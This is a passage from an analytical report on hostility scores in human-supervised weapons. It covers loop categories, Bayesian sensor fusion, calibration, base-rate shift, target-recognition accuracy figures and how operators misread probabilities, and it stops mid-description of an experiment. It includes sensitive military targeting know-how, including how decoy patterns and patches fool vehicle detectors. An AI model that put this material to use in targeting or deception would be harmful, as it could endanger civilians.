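# Reading a hostility score as certainty: overtrust and time pressure in human-supervised weapons

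## Supervised weapons and the score on the operator's screen

A supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The United States fielded early examples in the 1980s (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Patriot missile batteries on land and the Aegis system on warships could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator switched that mode on. Militaries have since added software that helps staff find targets, and some of it gives each possible target a hostility score, a number or grade for how likely it is to be an enemy.

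Critics worry that an operator who sees "80 percent hostile" and has a few seconds to object will treat the target as almost certainly hostile and let the attack go ahead. If the target turns out to be civilian, the supervision will not have prevented the mistake. How often this happens is hard to establish, and it depends first on what the operator's job is.

### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists classify weapons by what a person must do before the weapon attacks a particular target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists the three categories defined in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

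In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the system cannot attack until a person approves. Guided missiles are the typical example. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a fighter pilot firing at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot chooses the target using only radar data, its height and speed, and the result of an electronic "friend or foe" check, in which friendly aircraft answer a coded radio signal. The missile then steers itself to the target. So a person can be in the loop and still depend on a computer to identify the target.

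In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system will attack unless a supervising person stops it in time. Patriot and Aegis work this way in their automatic modes, and Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences of this type. These systems don't wait for approval because a missile or rocket can arrive before anyone could approve each shot. The time in which the supervisor can still stop an attack is the veto window, and it can be too short to be of use. Scharre and Horowitz accept that a controller may be unable to prevent the first wrong engagement and may only be able to shut the system down before the next. In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) attributes this to the time a person needs, even with a working off switch, to notice that something is wrong and work out what to do.

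In a human-out-of-the-loop arrangement, nobody can step in once the weapon is active. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into an enemy radar when it finds one. The people who launched it know what kind of target it will hit, but not which one.

These categories describe how a military uses a weapon as much as how engineers built it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. A change of procedure could therefore move the same drone from one category to the other.

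American policy may be shifting from human approval toward human supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

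### Sharkey's levels of control

The roboticist Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for limits on such weapons. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, divides human control more finely, into five levels:

1. A person thinks a target through before starting any attack.
2. The software offers a list of targets and a person picks from it.
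3. The software picks a target and a person has to approve the attack.
4. The software picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. The software picks a target and attacks with no person involved.

The first three are versions of human-in-the-loop, the fourth is human-on-the-loop and the fifth is human-out-of-the-loop. Sharkey regards the first as the ideal and the second as possibly acceptable, if the person has the time and attention to deliberate. He worries that a hurried person given a ranked list may simply take the top entry.

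Sharkey rejects the other three levels. At level 4, he argues, people under time pressure fall back on fast, automatic thinking, so they settle on one reading of an ambiguous scene and stop looking for others. A man firing a rifle looks like a fighter, though a glance around might show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Sharkey also argues that because a level 4 attack happens unless somebody objects, it undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians.

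Sharkey also rejects level 3, where the weapon does not attack until a person approves, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. If he is right, replacing the veto with an approval button would not by itself solve the problem. Defenders of supervised weapons have a strong reply in at least one setting. A ship under missile attack has no time for level 1, and the people aboard may die if someone insists on it. The reply is weaker for a slow target that might be carrying civilians.

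### Weapons that fire and software that recommends

Patriot fires missiles, whereas a decision-support system identifies, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the American Maven Smart System, Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender as examples of decision-support systems. All of them combine intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting decisions.

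The separation is not clean. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that such software can automate the steps that follow a decision, such as writing a target assignment in the right format and sending it to the unit that will shoot. A person still decides, but people may have little left to do between that decision and the shot.

Most of the public evidence about scores and hurried human review concerns decision-support systems, not weapons that fire by themselves, which limits what anyone can conclude about a veto. Doing nothing stops an attack that an officer has to approve, but allows one that a supervisor has to veto. The time pressure also differs. An incoming rocket leaves limited time to respond, whereas a headquarters reviewing a list of names could usually take longer if its commanders allowed it. In *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), one Israeli source described spending about 20 seconds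 on each target, though no incoming missile forced that pace. Findings from one setting may well apply to the other, but anyone applying them has to justify doing so case by case.

Secrecy makes this worse. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress. The office questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without such monitoring, it is hard to see how the Pentagon, let alone outsiders, would learn how often a score was wrong.

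### Where the score comes from

Hostility scores come from at least three kinds of processing, and the numbers do not mean the same thing.

The oldest kind classifies radar tracks. A track is the path of one object as sensors follow it, and the task is to work out whose object it is. NATO has a standard method for this, which Bodenmüller (2018), in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, sets out step by step. For each sensor, engineers estimate in advance how probable a given reading would be if the object were an enemy, a friend or a neutral. The software multiplies these probabilities across the sensors. It then weights the result by a prior, an estimate of how common each class of object is in the area, and rescales so that the classes add up to one. This is Bayes' rule:

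P(hostile | readings) = P(readings | hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ the same product summed over every class

Suppose, using invented figures, that a camera reading appears for 60 percent of hostile vehicles and 30 percent of civilian ones, and a radar reading for 80 percent of hostile vehicles and 40 percent of civilian ones. Multiplying the rates gives a probability of both readings appearing of 0.48 for a hostile vehicle and 0.12 for a civilian one. If the prior treats the two classes as equally common, a vehicle that produces both readings has a 0.48 ÷ 0.60, or 80 percent, probability of being hostile. The prior deserves suspicion because someone had to supply it. So does the multiplication, which is correct only if the two sensors' errors are independent within each class. Stroscher and Schneider (2000) state this assumption openly in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*,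 their account of a prototype in a German air-defence control centre.

The operator may never see the 80 percent. Bodenmüller notes that the software can display the probabilities but usually turns them into a recommended label, such as "unknown", "neutral", "suspect" or "hostile". It uses a table that assigns a loss to each kind of error, and recommends the label with the lowest expected loss. Suppose that, for the 80 percent vehicle, calling a civilian hostile has a loss of 10 and calling an enemy unknown has a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for "hostile" and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for "unknown", so the screen shows "unknown". If the base then goes on alert and its commanders raise the loss for missing an enemy to 5, the expected loss for "unknown" rises to 4 and the screen shows "hostile", even though the vehicle's behavior and the sensor data haven't changed. Stroscher and Schneider's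 prototype used a separate loss table for each alert state, so this kind of change is part of the design.

Image recognition is the second kind. Software trained on labelled pictures gives a number for how strongly a new image matches a category such as "tank" or "truck". That number reflects the object's appearance and does not show whether the people inside are enemies. A pickup truck in a war zone could belong to either side or to neither.

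The third kind ranks people by their behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* summarises reporting by the magazine +972 that Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, searched for those characteristics in the general population and gave each person a rating from 1 to 100. A rating of 80 on such a scale may mean only that the person resembles known militants more than most people do, not that 80 in 100 people with that rating are militants.

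Public sources document one prominent system that gives a numerical score, the decision-support system Lavender. The NATO method produces a coarse grade, with "suspect" one step below "hostile", and can show the probability behind it. Patriot's labels for aircraft include "friend", "assumed friend", "unknown" and "hostile". Some developers want displays to show more uncertainty. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, written by engineers for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that automated identification must convey uncertainty, and even ignorance, to the user.

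### Fifty-nine percent likely hostile

In *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, published in War on the Rocks, US military pilot Daniel Eichler and data engineer Ronald Thompson imagine how a soldier might handle a hostility score. A reconnaissance soldier on patrol sends a pocket-sized drone down the trail. Fifteen minutes later, his tablet alerts him that the drone has found three men a kilometre ahead and approaching. The software estimates a 59 percent chance that they are hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. He can investigate further, hand tracking over to a remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinate a strike.

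A hostility score of 59 percent should mean that of 100 groups given that score, 59 are hostile and 41 are not. Eichler and Thompson expect soldiers to read the score differently depending on their temperament and experience. Some will see roughly even odds, while others will see a figure well over half and treat the group as certainly hostile.

Eichler and Thompson warn that a soldier who does not understand the software may make either of two opposite mistakes. He may follow its score instead of using his own judgment, or he may dismiss the software, particularly after a group scored as probably hostile turns out to be harmless, even though a well-made score will be wrong in that way quite often. They predict that soldiers under stress will distrust and not use software whose workings they cannot see, which is nearly the reverse of what critics like Sharkey expect. Their essay draws on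 professional experience rather than an experiment, so it doesn't establish which mistake is more common, but it does show that overtrust is not the only plausible failure.

### The running example and the argument

The soldier on the trail has a large advantage because he can send the drone back for another look. Without that option, the problem is harder. For example, a system is defending a military base when a vehicle approaches and the operator's screen shows "80 percent hostile". The system will fire in ten seconds unless the operator stops it.

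This example is invented, and it puts together features that public sources describe separately: a percentage like those in decision-support software, and an automatic attack like those in air defence. The supervised weapons that Scharre and Horowitz surveyed in 2015 targeted missiles, rockets and aircraft, not cars on a road. No publicly documented system clearly matches the example in every respect. It is still a fair test of the critics' case, which comes down to five claims:

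1. **The score is not the chance the operator needs.** The operator needs to know how likely it is that this vehicle, on this road, is hostile. The 80 percent may measure something else.
2. **The operator reads it as certain.** The remaining 20 percent drops out of the decision.
3. **The operator defers to the machine.** This happens even when other evidence, such as the camera picture, gives a reason to doubt it.
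4. **Short time defeats the veto.** Ten seconds is too little to check the score and act on the result.
5. **Civilians are unlawfully killed as a result.** The deaths follow from the earlier failures, and they break the law of war.

Some of these claims can be true even if others are false. If the first is false and the score is exactly right, 20 of every 100 vehicles scored at 80 percent are still not hostile, so an operator who lets every attack proceed will still hit them. An operator can also understand what 80 percent means and defer anyway, believing the machine is more reliable or fearing being the one who let a bomb through. The time pressure described in the fourth claim might be enough to cause the harm, since a sceptical operator with a good grasp of probability may still run out of time. The fifth claim is the most demanding, because it requires that the operator's error caused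 the deaths and that the attack was unlawful, which a mistaken attack is not always.

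## What an 80 percent score does and does not tell the operator

Engineers quote several different percentages for the same recognition software, and the 80 percent on the operator's screen could be any of them. Some can be far higher than the chance that the approaching vehicle is hostile.

### Four kinds of percentage

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) defines three of these percentages for a detector that either flags something or stays silent. A hit is flagging a hostile vehicle, a miss is staying silent about one, a false alarm is flagging a harmless vehicle, and a correct rejection is staying silent about a harmless one.

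In this invented example, a detector flags 90 percent of hostile vehicles and 10 percent of harmless ones. The table shows the results when 1,000 vehicles pass the detector on each of two roads.

| Percentage | Formula | Road where half the vehicles are hostile | Road where one in twenty is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all vehicles | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
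| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 450 ÷ 500 = 90% | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% |
| Predictive value | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 450 ÷ 500 = 90% | 45 ÷ 140 = 32% |

The detector is equally good on both roads, and its accuracy and hit rate don't change. But on the second road there are 950 harmless vehicles, and a tenth of them set it off. Those 95 false alarms outnumber the 45 hits, so about two flagged vehicles in three are harmless. Bayes' rule gives the same result without counting vehicles:

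P(hostile | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14 = 32 percent

The rarer the threat, the less likely an alarm is to be correct. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that correctly classifies 95 percent of dangerous bags and 95 percent of safe ones. If one bag in a hundred is dangerous, only 16 percent of alarms are correct.

Overall accuracy can mislead as well. On the second road, software that never flagged anything would be 95 percent accurate. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) similarly warn doctors in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that it generally makes no sense to compare accuracy figures from groups with different base rates.

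Predictive value is closer to what the operator needs, but it lumps every flagged vehicle together, the barely suspicious with the blatant. A calibrated probability separates them. A score is calibrated if, among all vehicles that receive a given score, the share that are hostile equals the score:

P(hostile | score = 0.8) = 0.8, and likewise for every other value

At best, "80 percent hostile" means that 80 percent of the vehicles given that score are hostile. That describes the group, not the particular vehicle on the road. Suppose half of the vehicles scored at 80 percent come at night, when 65 percent of them are hostile, and half come by day, when 95 percent are. The score is calibrated overall, but it is too high at night and too low by day. A second system with a better camera might give the same vehicle 30 percent and be just as well calibrated.

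A calibrated score can still be uninformative. Flores and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who announces the same long-run average chance of rain every day. Similarly, if four in five vehicles on a road are hostile, software that scores every vehicle at 80 percent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator tell which ones are hostile.

### When the share of enemies changes

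A calibrated score depends on the base rate of hostile vehicles where the engineers calibrated it. Suppose half the vehicles in their trial were hostile, and the army then installs the system on a road where one in twenty is.

A score of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1 that the vehicle is hostile. In the trial the odds were even before anyone looked at the sensors, so the sensor readings account for the whole factor of 4. On the new road the starting odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4 gives 4 to 19. The probability that the vehicle is hostile is therefore 4/23, or about 17 percent, but the screen still shows 80 percent unless somebody corrects the software.

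Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the general formula, which banks use to adjust the estimated chance that a borrower will default. If *s* is the old score, *p* the old base rate and *q* the new one:

new score = (q/p) × s ÷ [(q/p) × s + ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) × (1 − s)]

With *s* = 0.8, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.05, this is 0.08 ÷ 0.46, or 17 percent again.

The correction can also raise the probability. Where 19 vehicles in 20 are hostile, the odds become 76 to 1 and the same vehicle is almost 99 percent likely to be hostile. This is the best case for using imperfect recognition software in an area without civilians. Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss a version of it in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the Pentagon's Maven program, had heard the argument that in a war at sea, commercial ships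 would have had time to leave a given area, so software that could detect a vessel there without identifying it might be good enough. The reasoning holds if the civilians have left. If some fishing boats never got the warning, the software's output won't reveal the mistake, because the assumed base rate didn't come from the software.

All of this assumes that only the base rate has changed. Hostile vehicles on the new road must produce the same sensor readings as hostile vehicles did in the trial, and harmless ones the same readings as harmless ones did. Statisticians call this label shift. Tasche stresses that knowing the new base rate isn't enough to determine the correction, because other kinds of change give other answers. If armed pickup trucks are much rarer on the new road, but any given one is as likely to be hostile as before, the 80 percent needs no correction. The true figure for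 the same vehicle could therefore be 17 percent or 80 percent, depending on a fact about the road that the operator cannot check in ten seconds.

When label shift does hold, software can estimate the new class proportions during operation and reweight the scores to match, as *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) describes. A busy junction would supply plenty of data for these estimates, but a base that sees a dozen vehicles a day might not.

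### Why a network's confidence is not a probability

This section has so far assumed that the score is calibrated, but the raw output of an image-recognition network usually isn't. The network produces a number for each category, and a standard formula converts any such set of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one. For example, it converts raw outputs of 2.4 for "hostile" and 1.0 for "civilian" into 80 percent and 20 percent. Training pushes the network to give high values to the correct labels on its training pictures, but this doesn't guarantee that its 80 percent answers on new pictures are right 80 percent of the time.

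To find out, engineers run the network on labelled pictures that it has not seen before. They sort its answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. A plot of the two is a reliability diagram. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

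Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, measured how closely confidence matched accuracy in six image networks, three recent and three older. ConvNeXt, one of the recent networks, named 86.2 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. Its calibration error was 0.094, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average.

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. Engineers divide the network's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to percentages. They choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled pictures. In the example above, a temperature of 2 would lower the 80 percent to 67, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 94. The network's top choice stays the same. For ConvNeXt, temperature scaling cut the error from 0.094 to 0.016.

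Calibration methods don't all work equally well on military images. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared several on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. Temperature scaling did best, while two other standard methods helped little or made calibration worse. When the network had only a tenth of the training images, one of those two methods left an error of 0.30 or 0.06, depending on how the researchers set one parameter. An operator therefore learns little from the word "calibrated" in a manual unless the manual also gives the method and the test data.

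Raw scores can also be too low. Earlier research had mostly found networks overconfident, but Hekler and colleagues found recent ones underconfident on familiar kinds of photographs. If an operator saw a raw score of 80 percent from such a network, the target identification would be right more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers also tested medical images and found that the results from ordinary photographs did not carry over well, so it would be rash to assume that they carry over to drone video.

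### Unfamiliar scenes and deliberate deception

Engineers calibrate a score on the images they have at the time, but wars move to new places. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of research on object detectors, reports that calibrated scores often become too high or too low in a new setting, by amounts that differ across classes and regions. Refitting the temperature requires labelled examples from the new setting. For a hostility score, someone has to find out which vehicles were actually hostile, and an army may never learn this about a vehicle it destroyed from a distance.

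Hekler and colleagues tested what happens without refitting, using photographs with 19 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. Damage generally raised the networks' confidence relative to their accuracy. This worsened the calibration of the older networks, which were already overconfident, but improved that of the recent ones, which had been underconfident. Temperature scaling helped on clean photographs but made calibration worse on some of the badly damaged ones, probably because it had removed the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the damage. At the worst level of damage, a network called EVA had a calibration error 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

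Radar detectors have a similar problem. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that when echoes in the field differ from those in training, detectors tend to become overconfident and may give high confidence to the wrong class. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that recalibration can correct a detector's confidence in fog, although its accuracy still falls. Operators would then see scores that better match the detector's accuracy, but more vehicles would have scores that indicate doubt.

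One reason for such failures is that a network may rely on the ground around a vehicle rather than the vehicle itself. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on the MSTAR radar images, and it classified ten vehicle types with 99 percent accuracy. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image to remove the vehicle and trained the network again. With only the surrounding ground to go on, it was still right 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

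A newer collection of images covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in several scenes. Shaya's network got 96.8 percent right on new images from the scenes it had trained on, but only 22.8 percent right in other scenes. Accuracy in those other scenes rose to 30.8 percent when the network was shown only the vehicle, so the background had been misleading it. Naming one of 40 types is harder than sorting tanks from buses, so a fielded system might do better. The size of the fall is still alarming, because an operator who saw only the 96.8 percent score would have had no warning of it.

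Shaya also tested the effect of gaps in the training images. Thirty vehicle types had images from two camera angles, while the other ten had images from only one. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart and the test images came from the angle missing from the ten types' training images, the network named those types correctly 9 percent of the time. It mislabeled 89.5 percent of their images as one of the thirty better-covered types, and it had no way to answer "unknown". Shaya describes such errors as confident misidentifications, although the experiment recorded only the network's labels, not its confidence in them.

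An enemy can also try to fool the software. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) describes decoys for catching video game players who cheat with aiming software. Patterned textures drew the software's top detection 96.9 percent of the time, at an average confidence of 79.3 percent, so a patch of decoration scored about as high as the vehicle in the example. Real objects are harder to disguise. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) reports tests of printable patches for the hulls of uncrewed boats against several camera detectors. Some patches made a detector miss the boat, but in 420 attempts none changed a hostile label to a harmless one. That is reassuring about enemies who want to pass as civilians, but the error that kills civilians is labeling something harmless as hostile.

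### How accurate military target recognition has been

A US Air Force test shows that software can report high confidence when its accuracy is low. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported the test, of experimental target-recognition software, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described in December 2021. The software first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson put the software's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent" and its confidence at 90 percent, and he blamed the low accuracy on the wrong training data.

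A score of 90 percent from that software would have meant about a one in four chance of being right. That estimate comes from a general's remarks about only one test, and Defense One reported no sample size or definition of accuracy. The cause Simpson gave is at least plausible, because accuracy in Shaya's experiments averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away.

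The best public accuracy figures for a widely used system are for Maven. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. But Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline, which makes the comparison with analysts look less reliable.

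Manson also described how algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green. In Ukraine they failed to recognise objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The scores began to recover after the Americans collected satellite images of Russian tanks and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms. This took time, though, and a military is most likely to meet unfamiliar conditions in the first days of a war.

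None of these figures gives a predictive value. Maven identified 60 percent of objects correctly, but that doesn't show how many of the things it marked as tanks were something else. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds drones in Ukraine, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A system with that low hit rate could produce many false alarms or none.

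The Maven figures are also at least two years old, and newer versions may be much better. The Pentagon could have demonstrated any improvement by July 2026, its own deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, it missed that deadline and has not said where the projects stand.

### What a perfectly calibrated 80 percent still allows

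Even if none of these problems applies, an operator who lets 100 attacks proceed at a score of 80 percent should expect about 20 to be wrong. If the errors are independent, the number will usually fall between 12 and 28.

Errors build up quickly over repeated attacks. If each target has an 80 percent chance of being hostile, the chance that all of them are hostile is 64 percent for two attacks (0.8 × 0.8), 33 percent for five and 11 percent for ten. An operator who lets ten such attacks proceed therefore has an 89 percent chance of having allowed at least one on a vehicle that was not hostile. Even at a score of 95 percent, the chance that all ten targets are hostile is only 60 percent.

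This also assumes that the errors are independent, and they may not be. The software might misidentify ten aid trucks of the same model in one convoy for the same reason. In the extreme case, all ten identifications are right or all ten are wrong. The chance of no wrong attacks then rises from 11 to 80 percent, but there is a 20 percent chance of attacking ten harmless vehicles. The average is two wrong attacks in ten either way.

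Holding fire is also dangerous, since an operator who stops all 100 attacks lets about 80 hostile vehicles reach the base. A guard with binoculars might be right less often than the software, and replacing the score with the guard's judgment would then lead to more mistakes. The arithmetic shows only that mistakes at this rate are a normal result of acting on an 80 percent score, even when the software works perfectly and the operator understands it.

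### What the score leaves out

A score is calculated from particular data, which may omit facts that matter to an attack, such as whether the records are current. The American strike on a school at Minab, in Iran, reportedly relied on intelligence that had not been updated to reflect the building's change of use. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Government Accountability Office flagged long-standing deficiencies in an ageing American target database in 2020, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. If the software accepts an old record without checking it, it can correctly calculate a high score for a building that is now a school.

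The score also doesn't show what counted as "hostile" when people labelled the training data. If they labelled every man with a rifle as hostile, a perfectly calibrated 80 percent means that 80 in 100 targets with that score would get the label, including any shepherds with rifles. Checking the score against more data labelled in the same way would not expose the problem. Even simpler labels have proved hard to get right. Manson told The Wire China that Maven first relied on volunteers from the US military to label objects in its video. Their work was inconsistent, and some were so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images.

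Finally, a hostile person or vehicle is not always lawful to attack. An enemy soldier who is surrendering is protected, and so is an enemy army's ambulance while it is doing medical work. The Americans who passed Maven's findings to Ukraine in 2022 were careful about this distinction, at least in their wording. Bateman and Manson describe them sharing "points of information", a term chosen to stop short of the legal definition of a target. A hostility score also does not account for bystanders. The vehicle in the example is still 80 percent likely to be hostile if a bus full of civilians pulls up beside it.

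## Reading a high probability as certainty

The critics argue that an operator will read 80 percent as certainty even when the score is calibrated. In this report, interpretation bias means reading an uncertain output as more certain than it is, or as a plain yes or no. The evidence that people do this with numbers is too weak to support the critics' argument, and some of it suggests the opposite.

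### What interpretation bias is and isn't

Rounding a probability to certainty pushes an operator's judgment toward the nearer extreme. An operator who turns 80 percent into "hostile" might also turn 5 percent into "safe". This differs from interpretation bias in clinical psychology, a tendency to see threat in ambiguous signs, which always pushes toward danger. An anxious person, for example, hears a noise at night and thinks of a burglar.

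Writers on algorithms use the term more broadly. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, apply it to any mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs. They imagine a monitoring system that assigns each person a "surveillance value". This value could measure how unsure the software is about the person's identity, how likely the person is to be doing something suspicious now, or how closely the person resembles past offenders.

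In 2018, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) applied the idea to weapons in *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. In one of its examples, a weapon fires on ships that cross a boundary, but its commander believes that it distinguishes friendly ships from hostile ones. The weapon fires on friendly ships that cross the line and spares hostile ships that stay just outside it. The commander's mistake is about what the output measures. This section is about a narrower mistake, in which an operator knows that 80 percent is the chance that the vehicle is hostile but still treats it as close to 100 percent.

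Three other errors are easy to confuse with this one:

- **Mistaking a hit rate for a predictive value.** An operator who makes this mistake has the wrong percentage, but may still understand that 90 percent leaves room for doubt.
- **Anchoring.** People tend to stay too close to the first number they see. If the camera then shows children in the back seat, the operator should drop far below 80 percent, but an anchored operator might only come down to 70. Anchoring holds the estimate near 80 and doesn't push it up to 100.
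- **Automation bias.** An operator can know that the score is wrong one time in five and still trust the machine over the camera picture. Rounding up doesn't even require a machine, since a patrol leader can do it with a scout's "probably hostile".

### When an attack is worth the risk

An operator who lets the weapon fire at a hostility score of 80 percent may also understand the score correctly and have decided that 80 percent is enough. Basic decision theory distinguishes that choice from a misreading.

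Let *W* be the cost of a wrong attack and *M* the cost of missing an enemy, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that the vehicle is hostile, then:

expected cost of attacking = (1 − p) × W

expected cost of holding fire = p × M

Attacking is the better choice only if the first line is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

p > W ÷ (W + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed enemy, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90 percent. An operator who correctly reads a score of 80 as 80 percent compares an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for attacking with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for holding fire, and stops the attack. An operator who cares equally about civilians but reads the same score as 99 percent compares 0.09 with 0.99 and lets the weapon fire.

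The formula can't determine how much worse one error is than the other. That is a moral and military judgment, and the threshold depends heavily on it. The threshold is 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad and 80 percent if a wrong attack is four times as bad as a wrong decision not to attack. In the earlier example of NATO's loss table, going on alert lowered the threshold from 91 to 67 percent, which is why the label for a vehicle with an 80 percent probability of being hostile changed to "hostile".

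Misreading the score changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the true probability and the one the operator perceives. If a wrong attack is three times as bad as a missed enemy, the threshold is 75 percent and both operators let the weapon fire. A small misreading may not matter either, since an operator who reads 80 percent as 85 will still stop the attack if the threshold is 90. The critics therefore need to show more than that people round up a little.

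An operator who fires at 80 percent may have rounded up or may have a low threshold, so the decision alone doesn't reveal a bias. In some systems commanders set the threshold, as Israeli commanders reportedly did for Lavender. A researcher could distinguish rounding up from a low threshold by asking operators how likely they think the vehicle is to be hostile, or by varying how bad a wrong attack is compared with a missed enemy. An operator who reads the score correctly stops firing at 80 percent once a wrong attack is more than four times as bad, while one who reads it as 99 percent continues until it is 99 times as bad.

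### Election forecasts and intelligence estimates

Eichler and Thompson recall in War on the Rocks that FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 30 percent chance of winning the 2016 American presidential election, and that many people took this to mean he could not win. They add that a patient with a 30 percent chance of surviving cancer may well find hope in that figure. If so, how people interpret a probability depends on what they want and fear, and a frightened operator might not round it in the same direction as a hopeful voter.

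The 2016 election is weaker evidence than it seems that people read a high probability as certainty. Other forecasters were far more confident than FiveThirtyEight, and the Huffington Post's model gave Hillary Clinton a 98 percent chance of winning. Some people who were sure she would win may have correctly understood a bad forecast.

In experiments reported in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that forecasts giving a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the outcome and confused many of them. This is good evidence that the format of a forecast affects belief, but it doesn't establish that people read 80 percent as 100. A modest lead in the polls can mean a high chance of winning, so some of the added certainty may have been justified.

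Intelligence agencies have had the same problem with verbal estimates. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what likelihood they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Operators could likewise read different probabilities into a label such as "suspect" on an air-defence screen.

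Numbers remove that ambiguity, but a common worry is that they create false confidence. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) tested this with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more interested in gathering further information, which is close to the opposite of what critics predict. But the respondents were answering survey questions about policy and had time to think.

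### A ten-second experiment with an imperfect detector

The experiment by Du and colleagues comes closer to the operator's situation. Sixty university students each used a joystick to keep a drifting green circle on a crosshair while also reporting whether a person appeared in any of four drone photographs. They could see only one display at a time, and switching took half a second. Each trial lasted ten seconds. An automated detector called out "Danger" when it recognised a person, and the student could report a threat at once or switch displays to check the photographs first.

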